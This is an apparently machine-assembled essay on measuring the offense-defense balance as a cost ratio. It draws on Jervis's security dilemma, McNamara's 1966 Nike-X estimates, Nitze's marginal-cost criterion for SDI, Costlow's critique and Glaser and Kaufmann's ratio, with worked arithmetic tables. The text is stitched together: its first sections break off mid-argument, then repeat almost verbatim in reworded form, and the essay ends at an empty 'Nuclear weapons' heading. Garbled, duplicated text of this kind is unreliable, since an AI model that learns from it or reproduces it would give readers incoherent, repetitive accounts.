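# Measuring the offense-defense balance as a cost ratio

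## The cost question in Jervis and Nitze

In international relations, the offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack and take territory compared with defending it. Offense-defense theorists argue that wars and arms races become more likely when attacking is easier, but they define and measure "easier" in different ways. One way is to ask how much one side has to spend to cancel what the other side has spent. In 1998 the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann turned that question into a ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs by the cost of the defender's forces. Robert Jervis had already asked the question in dollars in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), and American officials had been arguing about missile defense in much the same terms since the 1960s.

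The answer matters because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to become safer make other states less safe. States have few security measures as harmless as a householder's window bars. In Jervis's example, Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended. Germany could not rely on British assurances, because no world government enforces promises between states.

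The severity of the security dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance. Jervis argues that when defending is much easier than attacking, a state can make itself much more secure while making its neighbors only slightly less secure, and states that are content with what they have can all be fairly safe at once. When states can only become safe by expanding, even contented ones have to behave like aggressors.

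### Putting prices on weapons

Analysts who compare spending often start with particular weapons. A cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. Either side can go on top, so the number means nothing until the writer says which. In what follows the defender is on top: a ratio of 3 means that the defender pays three dollars to cancel one dollar of the attacker's. (Glaser and Kaufmann put the attacker on top, so their number runs the other way.)

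Air defense over Ukraine is a current case. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, put the cost of intercepting one of Russia's jet-powered Geran drones at anything from $2,000 to $4 million, with cheap interceptor drones keeping it affordable. Suppose, for illustration, that each Geran costs Russia $100,000. The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's then ranges from 0.02 to 40. Whatever the drone's true price, the defender's choice of interceptor can change the ratio by a factor of 2,000. The attacker's cost also varies by model. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026), the jet models lack the low cost that was the chief advantage of the earlier Gerans. The ratio compares only the two weapons, so it leaves out the radars and crews behind the interceptor and the damage a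 drone does if it isn't stopped.

After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, some analysts thought that cheap new anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had returned the advantage to the defense. Jervis cited prices of about $20,000 for a missile and half a million for a tank, so a state that only wanted to protect itself could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. Later studies of the war cast doubt on the analysts' view, and Jervis declined to judge who was right. The 25-to-1 ratio compares only purchase prices, but the cost of offsetting a tank also depends on how many missiles it takes to stop one in battle, with enemy infantry and artillery shooting back.

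### Two questions about the balance

Jervis divides the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces it could use to attack. The second is whether, with a given set of forces, it is better to attack first or wait to be attacked.

The spending question bears mostly on arms races. Jervis explains why in words rather than equations. When one side arms, the other feels less safe. If defense is cheap, the other side can restore its earlier level of safety by adding less than the first side added. The first side may respond, but its addition will be smaller still, and the buildup levels off.

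Suppose country A adds $100 million of forces, country B buys enough to offset them, A then buys enough to offset B's purchase, and so on. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Move | 50 cents offsets a dollar | Two dollars offset a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | 100 | 100 |
| B reacts | 50 | 200 |
| A reacts | 25 | 400 |
| B reacts | 12.5 | 800 |
| A reacts | 6.25 | 1,600 |
| Total so far | 193.75 | 3,100 |

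The total in the middle column approaches $200 million but never passes it. The total in the right-hand column grows without limit unless bankruptcy, war or a treaty stops it. At a ratio of exactly one dollar to one dollar, each side keeps adding $100 million indefinitely.

The table assumes that A sees every dollar B spends on protecting itself as a dollar B could spend on attacking. This is often too pessimistic. If B buys only fixed fortifications, A has no reason to react and the race ends after B's first move, even at two dollars for one. If 40 percent of each side's new forces could also attack, each reaction is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times the one before, and the race still dies away. Jervis treats whether defensive weapons and policies differ from offensive ones as a separate variable, and he thinks such a difference can relieve the security dilemma even more than a cheap defense can. So no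 one can tell from a cost ratio alone whether an arms race will run away.

Jervis writes that cheap defense will "probably" prevent an arms race, provided the states have reasonable ideas of how much security they need. A government that wants a wide margin of superiority will buy more forces than its defense requires at every step, whatever the cost ratio.

Whether it is better to strike first determines crisis stability, which is how likely a crisis is to become a war. By then, both sides have already spent the money on their forces. If the side that moves first can destroy much of the other's force, waiting is dangerous, and each government knows that the other has made the same calculation. Jervis finds this pattern among the armies in the summer of 1914, but not the navies. The armies rushed to attack because each side believed that the first to move could disrupt the other's mobilization.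 The fleets prepared to defend themselves because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made an attack on an enemy harbor hopeless. Trenches and machine guns proved the armies' belief badly wrong, but it had still driven the decisions, so even a correctly measured balance may not predict what governments do.

The relative cost of offense and defense often affects the incentive to strike first. If a dollar of offense overcomes a dollar of defense and both sides have equal military budgets, both will probably buy offensive forces and then find it attractive to use them first. But the incentive also depends on how vulnerable the forces are. A bomber on an open airfield or an unsheltered missile has to be launched before the enemy hits it, while the same missile in a hardened silo can wait. Missile defense planners therefore had to worry that a defense could be cheap to expand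 but so exposed that it invited a first strike.

### Missile defense from 1966 to 1985

US officials were doing cost-exchange calculations on missile defense well before Jervis's article. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, assessed Nike-X, a proposed network of radars and interceptor missiles. A light version would defend 25 cities for about $9.9 billion, and a heavy version would defend 50 cities for about $19.4 billion. McNamara warned that past experience suggested the true costs would be 50 to 100 percent higher.

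His staff estimated how many Americans would die under each version in an all-out war in 1976 if the Soviet Union struck first. With no defense, about 100 million would die. The light version would cut that to 15 million and the heavy one to 10 million, if the Soviets did not respond to the defense. If they responded with new mobile missiles, deaths would rise back to 90 million with 200 missiles against the light version, and to 75 million with 650 against the heavy one.

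The memorandum also estimated what a Soviet response would cost. The estimate depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack.

| American deaths thought enough to deter (millions) | Soviet cost to offset | US cost of the defense | US dollars per Soviet dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | $1 | $4 | 4 |
| 33 | $1 | $2 | 2 |
| 44 | $1 | $1 | 1 |
| 55 | $1.25 | $1 | 0.8 |
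| 66 | $1.67 | $1 | 0.6 |

The same defense costs four times as much as the Soviet response in the top row and less than the response in the bottom two, because restoring a threat to kill 66 million people takes many more missiles than restoring a threat to kill 22 million. The cost ratio therefore depended on the Soviet goal. The estimates also changed from year to year. Jeffrey Kitchen (1966), briefing the Secretary of State on the Pentagon's plans, noted that earlier studies had put the American cost at 2 to 10 times the Soviet cost of overcoming the defense, while the new ones made the two about equal.

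Even with costs equal, McNamara still advised against using Nike-X to defend cities from a Soviet attack. He thought it virtually certain that the Soviets would pay whatever it took to keep their deterrent, so both countries would spend a great deal "without any gain in real security to either side." In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which all but banned such defenses.

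President Reagan reopened the matter in March 1983 with the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). On February 20, 1985, his arms control adviser Paul Nitze gave a speech in Philadelphia on what a new defense would have to achieve before the United States deployed it. The text appears in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. Nitze's conditions are now usually counted as three. First, the defense has to work. Second, it has to survive an attack on itself, since a vulnerable defense would be a tempting target for a first strike. Third, it has to be "cost effective at the margin," which he explained as cheap enough to expand that the other side has no incentive to add offensive forces to overcome it.

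"At the margin" means that the comparison is between the next step on each side. Suppose the United States has already spent $10 billion on a working defense, and the Soviets then add a warhead for $10 million. The defense passes if stopping that warhead costs $8 million and fails if it costs $12 million. The $10 billion is not counted, though it would be in a comparison of total costs such as Glaser and Kaufmann's. The attacker can also choose the cheapest next step. If a $1 million decoy can draw off an $8 million interceptor, the Soviets will buy decoys, and a defense that passed against the warhead will now fail. Nitze made this explicit in 1986, when he compared the defender's cost with the cost of countermeasures as well as of extra missiles.

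A White House fact sheet of June 1985, reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment, tied survivability to crisis stability and marginal cost to the fear of a runaway Soviet buildup. It described the cost test as "much more than an economic argument." Jervis had separated the same two dangers, crisis instability and arms racing, seven years earlier. Nitze need not have borrowed from him, since a 1966 Pentagon memorandum already contained the arms-race half of the reasoning.

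Nitze's test also had a political use. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, quotes the missile defense campaigner Daniel Graham as saying that the criteria were meant "to kill" SDI's prospects. General William Burns, who had served under Nitze in arms talks, replied that they were a formula for killing an early, imprudent deployment. Whether the test is a good one does not depend on which of them was right about the motive.

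### Is cost the right standard?

Matthew Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, thinks the marginal cost test has far too much influence. Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy and a former Pentagon official, accepts that stopping a missile probably costs more than building one, but he objects that the comparison leaves out what the missile would have hit. If the United States intercepted ten North Korean warheads on their way to American cities, no sensible person would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads. He adds that the Pentagon doesn't apply the test elsewhere. It bought the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* for about $13 billion, though a weapon that could sink it surely costs far less. He thinks officials should first decide how much they value what they are defending, and only then ask what to pay.

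Costlow's standard seems right for deciding how much to spend against a fixed threat, because a city is worth more than an interceptor. But the city's value is enough to justify the spending only if the number of incoming warheads stays the same, and Nitze was concerned that it would not. In the 1966 estimates, $19.4 billion saves 90 million lives against an unchanged Soviet force, and by that standard it would be absurd to refuse. Once the Soviets respond, they have 650 more missiles, the same money saves 25 million lives, and the United States has to decide whether to pay for another round. Saving 25 million lives is still worth a great deal, so the defense still has value despite the arms-race argument, but the buyer has to judge that value by the protection that remains after the other side responds.

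Costlow's better argument, to my reading of the dispute's logic, is about whether the other side moves at all.

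## The cost question in Jervis and Nitze

The offense-defense balance is a term from international relations for how easy it is to attack and take territory compared with defending it. Offense-defense theorists argue that wars and arms races become more likely when attacking is easier, but they define and measure "easier" in different ways. One measure is how much money one side has to spend to cancel what the other side has spent. American officials had been arguing about missile defense in much the same terms since the 1960s, and Robert Jervis used dollars to compare offense and defense in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In 1998, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann turned the comparison into a defined ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the defender's forces.

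The cost question matters because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to become safer make other states less safe. States have few protective measures as harmless as bars on a house's windows. In Jervis's example, Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever Britain intended. Since no world government enforces promises between states, Germany could not rely on a British promise to use the navy only for defense.

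The severity of the security dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance. Jervis argues that when defense is much easier than offense, a state can make itself much more secure while making its neighbors only slightly less so, and states that are content with what they have can all be fairly safe at once. But if states can become safe only by expanding, even contented ones have to behave like aggressors.

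### Putting prices on weapons

Analysts who compare spending often start with particular weapons. A cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. Either side can go on top, so the number means nothing until the writer says which. In what follows the defender is on top: a ratio of 3 means that the defender pays three dollars to cancel one dollar of the attacker's. (Glaser and Kaufmann put the attacker on top, so their number runs the other way.)

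Air defense over Ukraine is a current example. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, put the cost of intercepting one of Russia's jet-powered Geran drones at anywhere from $2,000 to $4 million, with cheap interceptor drones keeping the expense affordable. If each Geran cost Russia $100,000, a round number used only for illustration, the ratio of interception cost to drone cost would range from 0.02 to 40. Whatever the drone's true price, the defender's choice of interceptor can change the ratio by a factor of 2,000. The drone's price can also change the ratio. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026), the jet models lack the low cost that was the earlier Gerans' chief advantage. The ratio compares only the two weapons, leaving out the radars and crews that support the interceptor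 and the damage a drone does when it isn't stopped.

After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, some analysts thought that cheap new anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given the advantage back to the defense. Jervis put the price of a missile at about $20,000 and a tank at half a million, so a state that only wanted to protect itself could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. Later studies of the war cast doubt on the analysts' view, and Jervis declined to judge who was right. The 25-to-one ratio compares only purchase prices, but the cost of offsetting a tank also depends on how many missiles it takes to stop one in battle, with enemy infantry and artillery shooting back.

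### Two questions about the balance

Jervis splits the balance into a question about spending and a question about striking first. On spending, he asks whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces it could use to attack. On striking first, he asks whether a state with a given set of forces does better by attacking or by waiting to be attacked.

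The spending question bears mostly on arms races. Jervis gives his reasoning in words rather than equations. When one side arms, the other feels less safe. If defense is cheap, the other side can restore its earlier level of safety by adding less than the first side added. The first side may respond, but by adding even less, so the arms race levels off.

For example, country A might add $100 million of forces. Country B then buys enough to offset them, A buys enough to offset B's purchase, and so on. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

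| Move | 50 cents offsets a dollar | Two dollars offset a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | 100 | 100 |
| B reacts | 50 | 200 |
| A reacts | 25 | 400 |
| B reacts | 12.5 | 800 |
| A reacts | 6.25 | 1,600 |
| Total so far | 193.75 | 3,100 |

In the middle column, the total approaches $200 million but never passes it. In the right-hand column, it keeps growing until bankruptcy, war or a treaty stops it. At a ratio of exactly one dollar to one dollar, each side keeps adding another $100 million each time, indefinitely.

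The table assumes that A sees every dollar B spends on protecting itself as a dollar B could spend on attacking. That is often too pessimistic. If B buys only fixed fortifications, A has no reason to react and the race ends after B's first move, even at two dollars for one. If 40 percent of each side's new forces could also attack, each reaction is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times the one before, and the race still dies away. Jervis treats whether defensive weapons and policies differ from offensive ones as a separate variable, and he thinks such a difference can relieve the security dilemma even more than a cheap defense can. A cost ratio alone is therefore not enough to predict whether an arms race will run away.

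Jervis also says only that cheap defense will "probably" prevent an arms race, provided the states have reasonable ideas of how much security they need. A government that wants a wide margin of superiority will build more than enough to offset its rival's forces at every step, whatever the cost ratio.

Whether striking first brings an advantage determines crisis stability, meaning how likely a crisis is to become a war. By the time a crisis begins, the governments have already spent the money on their forces. If the side that moves first can destroy much of the other's force, waiting is dangerous, and each government knows that the other has made the same calculation. Jervis finds both a strong incentive to strike first and the lack of one in the summer of 1914. The armies rushed to attack because each side believed that the first to move could disrupt the other's mobilization. The fleets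 prepared to defend themselves because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made an attack on an enemy harbor hopeless. The belief about the armies proved badly wrong once trenches and machine guns dominated the fighting, but governments had acted on it, so even a correctly measured balance may not predict what governments do.

The question of relative cost and the question of whether it pays to strike first often have the same answer. If a dollar of offense overcomes a dollar of defense and both sides have equal defense budgets, both will probably buy offensive forces and then find it attractive to use them first. But the answers can differ, because the second also depends on how vulnerable the weapons are. A bomber on an open airfield or a missile without a shelter has to fly before the enemy hits it, while the same missile in a hardened silo can wait. A defense could therefore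 be cheap to expand but so exposed that it invites a first strike, a problem missile defense planners had to worry about.

### Missile defense from 1966 to 1985

US officials were making cost-exchange calculations for missile defense well before Jervis wrote. In late 1966, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara assessed Nike-X, a proposed network of radars and interceptor missiles, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. A light version would defend 25 cities for about $9.9 billion, and a heavy version would defend 50 cities for about $19.4 billion. He warned that past experience suggested the actual costs would be 50 to 100 percent higher.

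He then estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976 if the Soviet Union struck first. With no defense, about 100 million would die. The light version would cut that to 15 million and the heavy one to 10 million if the Soviets did not respond to the defense. If they responded by adding mobile missiles, 200 against the light version or 650 against the heavy one, deaths would rise to 90 million and 75 million, respectively.

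McNamara also estimated the cost of the Soviet response. His estimate depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to threaten to deter an attack.

| American deaths thought enough to deter (millions) | Soviet cost to offset | US cost of the defense | US dollars per Soviet dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | $1 | $4 | 4 |
| 33 | $1 | $2 | 2 |
| 44 | $1 | $1 | 1 |
| 55 | $1.25 | $1 | 0.8 |
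| 66 | $1.67 | $1 | 0.6 |

The same kind of defense has a four-to-one cost disadvantage in the top row and a cost advantage in the bottom two. The ratio depended on the Soviet goal, because restoring a threat to kill 66 million people takes many more missiles than restoring a threat to kill 22 million. The estimates also changed from year to year. Jeffrey Kitchen (1966), briefing the Secretary of State on the Pentagon's plans, noted that earlier studies had put the American cost at 2 to 10 times the Soviet cost of overcoming the defense, while the new ones found the two costs about equal.

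Even with equal costs, McNamara advised against using Nike-X to defend cities from a Soviet attack. He thought it virtually certain that the Soviets would act to keep their deterrent, so that both countries would spend a great deal more "without any gain in real security to either side." He did recommend a light deployment for other purposes, such as stopping a small Chinese attack. In 1972 the two superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which all but banned such defenses.

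President Reagan reopened the matter in March 1983 with the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). On February 20, 1985, his arms control adviser Paul Nitze gave a speech in Philadelphia on the conditions a new defense would have to meet before the United States deployed it. The text appears in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for Congress. Writers now usually count three conditions. The defense has to work, it has to survive an attack on itself, since a vulnerable defense would be a tempting target for a first strike, and it has to be "cost effective at the margin." Nitze explained that this meant the defense must be cheap enough to expand that the other side has no incentive to add offensive forces to overcome it.

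"At the margin" means comparing the cost of each side's next step. Suppose the United States has already spent $10 billion on a working defense, and the Soviets then add a warhead for $10 million. The defense passes if it can stop that warhead for less, say with an $8 million interceptor, and fails if stopping it costs more. The $10 billion already spent does not count, though it would in a comparison of total costs such as Glaser and Kaufmann's. The attacker can also choose the cheapest next step. If a $1 million decoy can draw off the $8 million interceptor, the Soviets will buy decoys instead of warheads, and the defense will fail. Nitze made this explicit in 1986, when he compared the defender's cost with the cost of countermeasures as well as extra missiles.

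In a June 1985 fact sheet, also reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment, the White House tied survivability to crisis stability, and marginal cost to the fear of a runaway Soviet buildup. It called the cost test "much more than an economic argument." Jervis had separated the same two dangers, crisis instability and an arms race, seven years earlier. Nitze did not necessarily borrow from him, since a 1966 Pentagon memorandum already contained the arms-race half of the reasoning.

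The test also had a political use. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, quotes the missile defense campaigner Daniel Graham, who said the criteria were meant "to kill" SDI's prospects. General William Burns, who had served under Nitze in arms talks, replied that they were a formula for killing an early, imprudent deployment. Either man could be right about the motive, but the motive doesn't affect whether the test is a good one.

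### Is cost the right standard?

Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy and a former Pentagon official, argues in *A Curious Criterion* (2022) that the marginal cost test has far too much influence. He accepts that stopping a missile probably costs more than building one, but objects that the comparison leaves out what the missile would have hit. If the United States intercepted ten North Korean warheads on their way to American cities, no sensible person would object that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads. The Pentagon also does not apply the test elsewhere. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it surely costs far less. Costlow thinks officials should decide how much they value what they are defending before they ask what to pay.

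Costlow's standard seems right for deciding how much to spend against a fixed threat, since a city is worth more than an interceptor. But the value of the city is enough to justify the spending only if the number of incoming warheads stays fixed, and Nitze worried that it would grow. In the 1966 estimates, $19.4 billion saves 90 million lives against an unchanged Soviet force, and by Costlow's standard it would be absurd to refuse. Once the Soviets respond, the same money saves 25 million lives, the Soviets have 650 more missiles, and the United States has to decide whether to pay for another round. Saving 25 million lives is still worth a great deal, but the arms-race argument means that the buyer has to value the defense by the protection left after the other side responds.

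Costlow makes a stronger point when he questions whether the adversary will respond at all. Nitze's reasoning assumes an adversary that knows the exchange rate, wants to beat the defense, can afford to, and does not believe it can beat the defense already. The historical record is mixed. The United States had justified putting several warheads on each missile as a way to get through Soviet defenses, but it continued the practice after the 1972 treaty had almost eliminated those defenses. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes George Rathjens, who observed in 1974 that the treaty's supporters had expected the arms race to slow and it had not. The office adds that nobody can know how much faster the race would have gone without the treaty. The marginal cost test applies most strongly to an adversary like the Soviet Union of 1966, which McNamara judged able and determined to restore its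 deterrent, and much less to a country as poor as North Korea, the source of the ten warheads in Costlow's example.

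## Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio: definition, assumptions and arithmetic

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, set out to measure the balance for a whole war, whereas Nitze's cost test applied to one weapon system and each side's next step. Their ratio is the cost of the cheapest force that could take the territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need to spend $30 billion, the balance is 3.

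A higher ratio means a stronger defense, the reverse of what the name "offense-defense balance" suggests. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, remarked that "defense-offense balance" would be a more precise name for a number built the same way.

Some scholars instead measure the balance by the attacker's casualties per defender or per unit of territory taken, as Blagden explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021), partly because critics regard the cost ratio as impossible to measure. Historians can count the dead after a war, whereas Y is the price of a force that may never have existed. But a government can't work out from a casualty count what it would have to buy.

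Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, suggested subtracting how well a state expects to do by defending against an attack from how well it expects to do by attacking. Any feature of technology or geography that raises this difference shifts the balance toward offense. If two states face each other across water, for instance, a wider channel lowers the difference. It also raises Y/X, because the attacker has to buy more ships, so the two measures will often show the same shift in the balance. But the expected values depend on how much leaders want what they would win, which is hard to compare with a budget.

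### Combining the ratio with power

The main attraction of a cost ratio is that an analyst can combine it with the two states' resources. Divide the attacker's resources by the defender's, then divide the result by the balance:

attacker's prospects = (attacker's resources ÷ defender's resources) ÷ (Y/X)

If both states put the same share of their resources into the relevant forces, the attacker can afford to win when the result is above 1 but not when it is below 1. With a balance of 3, an attacker twice as rich as the defender gets 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 and can't afford to win. An attacker four times as rich gets 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 and can, even though the balance still favors defense.

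Assuming that both states spend the same share of their economies on forces is a simplification. Suppose the attacker's economy is worth $400 billion, the defender's is worth $100 billion, and the ratio is 3 to 1. If each spends 5 percent on its forces, the attacker has $20 billion and needs only $15 billion. If the defender raises its share to 8 percent, the attacker needs $24 billion and the attack fails. Military skill, meaning how well a state designs its strategy and uses its forces, can also change the outcome. Glaser and Kaufmann treat it as separate from both resources and the balance.

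Keeping these things apart prevents a common confusion. Fearon warns that "offensive advantage" can mean either that attacking is attractive compared with defending or only that one particular state would probably win if it attacked. The attacker four times as rich as its victim has an advantage only in the second sense.

### What the analyst has to specify

Y is the cost of the cheapest attacking force that would succeed. The analyst can calculate it only after specifying what counts as success, how many lives the attacker would sacrifice for it, and how well each side will fight.

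A government can often reduce its casualties by spending more, because a larger force may win faster and lose fewer people. Suppose that against a $10 billion defense, a $20 billion force would win with 200,000 dead and a $40 billion force would win with 20,000. The balance is 2 for an attacker willing to accept the higher toll and 4 for one that isn't, even though the weapons and geography are the same. So the cost ratio has some of the same difficulty as Fearon's measure, because it still depends partly on the losses leaders are willing to accept.

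The ratio depends just as much on the attacker's territorial goal. Seizing a border province may take a force only slightly more expensive than the defender's, while occupying the whole country may take one several times as expensive. Both ratios can be correct, but an analyst worried about a quick land grab who uses the one for total conquest will greatly overestimate the defender's safety.

Success also has to be judged by the outcome of the war. Germany overran most of Belgium and much of northern France in 1914 and still lost in 1918. A weapon that helps attackers break through a line lowers Y only if the breakthrough lets them take and keep the territory they wanted. Likewise, a defender's counterattack counts as defense, even though its troops are advancing.

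Glaser and Kaufmann then assume that both sides choose the best forces and strategies open to them. Without this optimality assumption, one side's blunders would be counted as a property of the weapons. Fearon gives a nuclear example. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike favor defense, but bombers crowded onto exposed airfields give the enemy a reason to attack. That incentive comes from the bombers' poor placement and doesn't show that nuclear weapons in general favor offense.

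Tanks are a harder case. They are conventionally thought to have favored offense in the 1930s, though few military leaders outside Germany realized it. Yet analysts of the 1970s and 1980s often thought defense had the advantage between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, whose armies had many tanks. Fearon reasons that if every army of the 1930s had used tanks as well as possible, defense might have had the advantage then too. Germany's head start in using them well would then count as a change in the balance of power, not in the offense-defense balance. In Glaser and Kaufmann's terms, it would largely be a difference in skill. To predict what governments will do, Fearon would still use the doctrines armies actually had.

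Finally, the ratio is specific to a pair of states. France and Germany share a land border, while the Channel protects Britain, so a German attack on France and a German attack on Britain have different balances even if all three countries have identical weapons. Each pair also has two balances, one for each possible attacker, and the two can differ widely.

### The compound balance

A state that only wants to be safe from a neighbor can buy enough forces to hold off an attack, or enough to defeat the neighbor first. Multiplying the two states' directional balances shows which is cheaper. Glaser and Kaufmann call for this compound balance because neither directional balance alone can show this.

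Suppose B's forces cost F. If B needs 6 times A's spending to conquer A, then A can defend itself for F ÷ 6. If A needs half of B's spending to conquer B, then A can conquer B for F × 1/2. Attacking therefore costs A (F × 1/2) ÷ (F ÷ 6) = 1/2 × 6 = 3 times as much as defending. F cancels out, so the size of B's forces does not affect the ratio.

The table works this out for Glaser and Kaufmann's two examples, with $12 billion of enemy forces as an illustrative starting point.

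| Directional balances | State | Cost of defending ($ billion) | Cost of attacking ($ billion) | Attacking ÷ defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 6 | A | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 1/2 and 6 | B | 24 | 72 | 3 |
| 3 and 3 | Either | 4 | 36 | 9 |

The top row is surprising because A can conquer B for half of what B has spent, yet A can make itself safe for a third of the cost of attacking. B is in a much worse position, since it must spend $24 billion to hold off $12 billion of A's forces, but defending is still cheaper for B than attacking.

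The same product also indicates how easily both states can be safe at once. With balances of 1/2 and 6, B is safe if it spends more than twice as much as A, and A is safe if B spends less than six times as much as A. If A spends $2 billion, both are safe as long as B spends between $4 billion and $12 billion, a range whose top is 3 times its bottom. With balances of 3 and 3, if A spends $3 billion, both are safe as long as B spends between $1 billion and $9 billion, a factor of 9. With balances of 1/2 and 1, B would have to spend more than twice as much as A to be safe itself, but less than A for A to be safe. The security dilemma is then as bad as it can be, because no pair of budgets makes both states safe.

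This arithmetic assumes that each state can use all its forces for either attack or defense, that the directional balances stay the same as the forces grow, and that both states want security. If A simply wants B's land, the directional balance of 1/2 matters more to B than the compound balance of 3.

### What counts toward the balance

Glaser and Kaufmann include five factors: technology, geography, force size, nationalism and the resources an attacker captures during the war. Offense-defense theorists have generally held that technology helps attackers when it improves mobility, because they have to advance, and helps defenders when it improves firepower, because they have to stop the advance. Mountains, rivers and distance raise the attacker's costs. Force size matters because a small army on a long frontier leaves gaps, while a large one can cover the whole line and keep reserves behind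 it. Nationalism usually raises the attacker's costs too, since people tend to fight hard for their own country and may go on resisting after their army has lost.

Captured resources lower the attacker's costs. If a campaign takes $30 billion of forces against a $10 billion defense, but seized fuel and factories supply $6 billion of what the attacker needs, the balance falls from 3 to 2.4. As Lynn-Jones points out, only resources that help pay for the conquest belong in this calculation. Profits after the war may strongly motivate an attack, but they don't reduce the forces needed to win.

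Alliances are the most important omission. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera counts them, along with whether neutral countries tend to join the weaker or the stronger side. Reliable allies do make a country harder to conquer, but mainly by adding resources, which are already part of the power calculation. Suppose the balance is 1.5 and the attacker is twice as rich as the defender, so its prospects are 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33. If the defender gains an equally rich ally, the attacker's prospects fall to 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 and the attack fails, but the balance is still 1.5.

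Fearon has a further objection to counting alliances. If "defense has the advantage" partly means that states are practicing defensive diplomacy, then the claim that defensive advantages bring peace is close to the claim that war is less likely when states try to avoid it. Van Evera found that war and peace since 1815 largely followed the offense-defense balance. Fearon thinks nearly all of that result comes from judgments about whether Britain, and later Bismarck, were acting to restrain aggressors, which would make it mostly a finding about diplomacy, even if it is true.

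Glaser and Kaufmann also exclude first-move advantages, which keeps Jervis's two questions separate. A single number covering both would obscure the danger of a defense that is cheap but vulnerable to a first strike.

### The case for technology alone

Some theorists would also remove geography, nationalism and every other factor except technology. According to Blagden, they argue that technology is the only factor that every version of the theory includes and the only one that applies to all states at once, and that a long list of factors lets a theorist explain any war after the fact by picking whichever one fits.

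Lynn-Jones, who had defended this narrower definition in 1995, later imagined how the US Army might measure it. Each year, a defending commander at the Army's training center in the California desert would get a fixed budget to buy any conventional weapons at current prices. An attacking commander would get increasing budgets until the attackers won a set share of the exercises, such as 70 or 90 percent. The budget they needed would be that year's balance for the whole world. The terrain and training would stay the same from year to year, so a change in the number would reflect a change in technology.

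A single global number is useful for explaining patterns across the international system, such as how many states survive or how quickly alliances form. Glaser and Kaufmann's pairwise ratios are poorly suited to that, unless one factor is strong enough to dominate every pair. But a government wants to know whether its own neighbor can conquer it, and an average over all terrain is a poor guide for a country behind a sea or on an open plain. By 2001 Lynn-Jones no longer insisted on one definition and thought the choice should depend on what the researcher wants to explain. The pairwise ratio seems clearly better for estimating what an attacker must spend.

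### Total and marginal cost

Y/X is a ratio of total spending, so it can disagree with Nitze's test, which compares the next increment of spending on each side. If the attacker always needs exactly three times the defender's spending, both comparisons give 3. They differ when the ratio changes with the size of the forces, as it should if larger armies leave fewer gaps.

Suppose, for illustration, that when the defender spends X, the attacker needs to spend Y = X²/100, with both amounts in billions of dollars. One more dollar of defense then raises the attacker's cost by X/50 dollars, the slope of that curve.

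| Defender's spending, X | Attacker's requirement, Y | Y/X | Attacker's cost per extra dollar of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75 | 56.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 150 | 225 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

When the defender has spent $75 billion, the total ratio is 0.75, which favors offense because the attacker can win by spending less than the defender has. But the attacker must spend about $1.50 to overcome the next dollar of defense, so that dollar passes Nitze's test. The two measures give opposite results whenever the defender's spending is between $50 billion and $100 billion.

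Both are correct. An attacker with $60 billion can beat the $75 billion defense today, and a government would miss this danger if it looked only at the marginal figure. But the defender can fix the problem by adding about $2.5 billion, so looking only at the total might lead a government to wrongly give up on defense.

Conversely, a defense can have a total ratio well above 1 but fail Nitze's test on the next dollar if early spending stops the easy attacks and later spending achieves less and less.

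### Nuclear weapons

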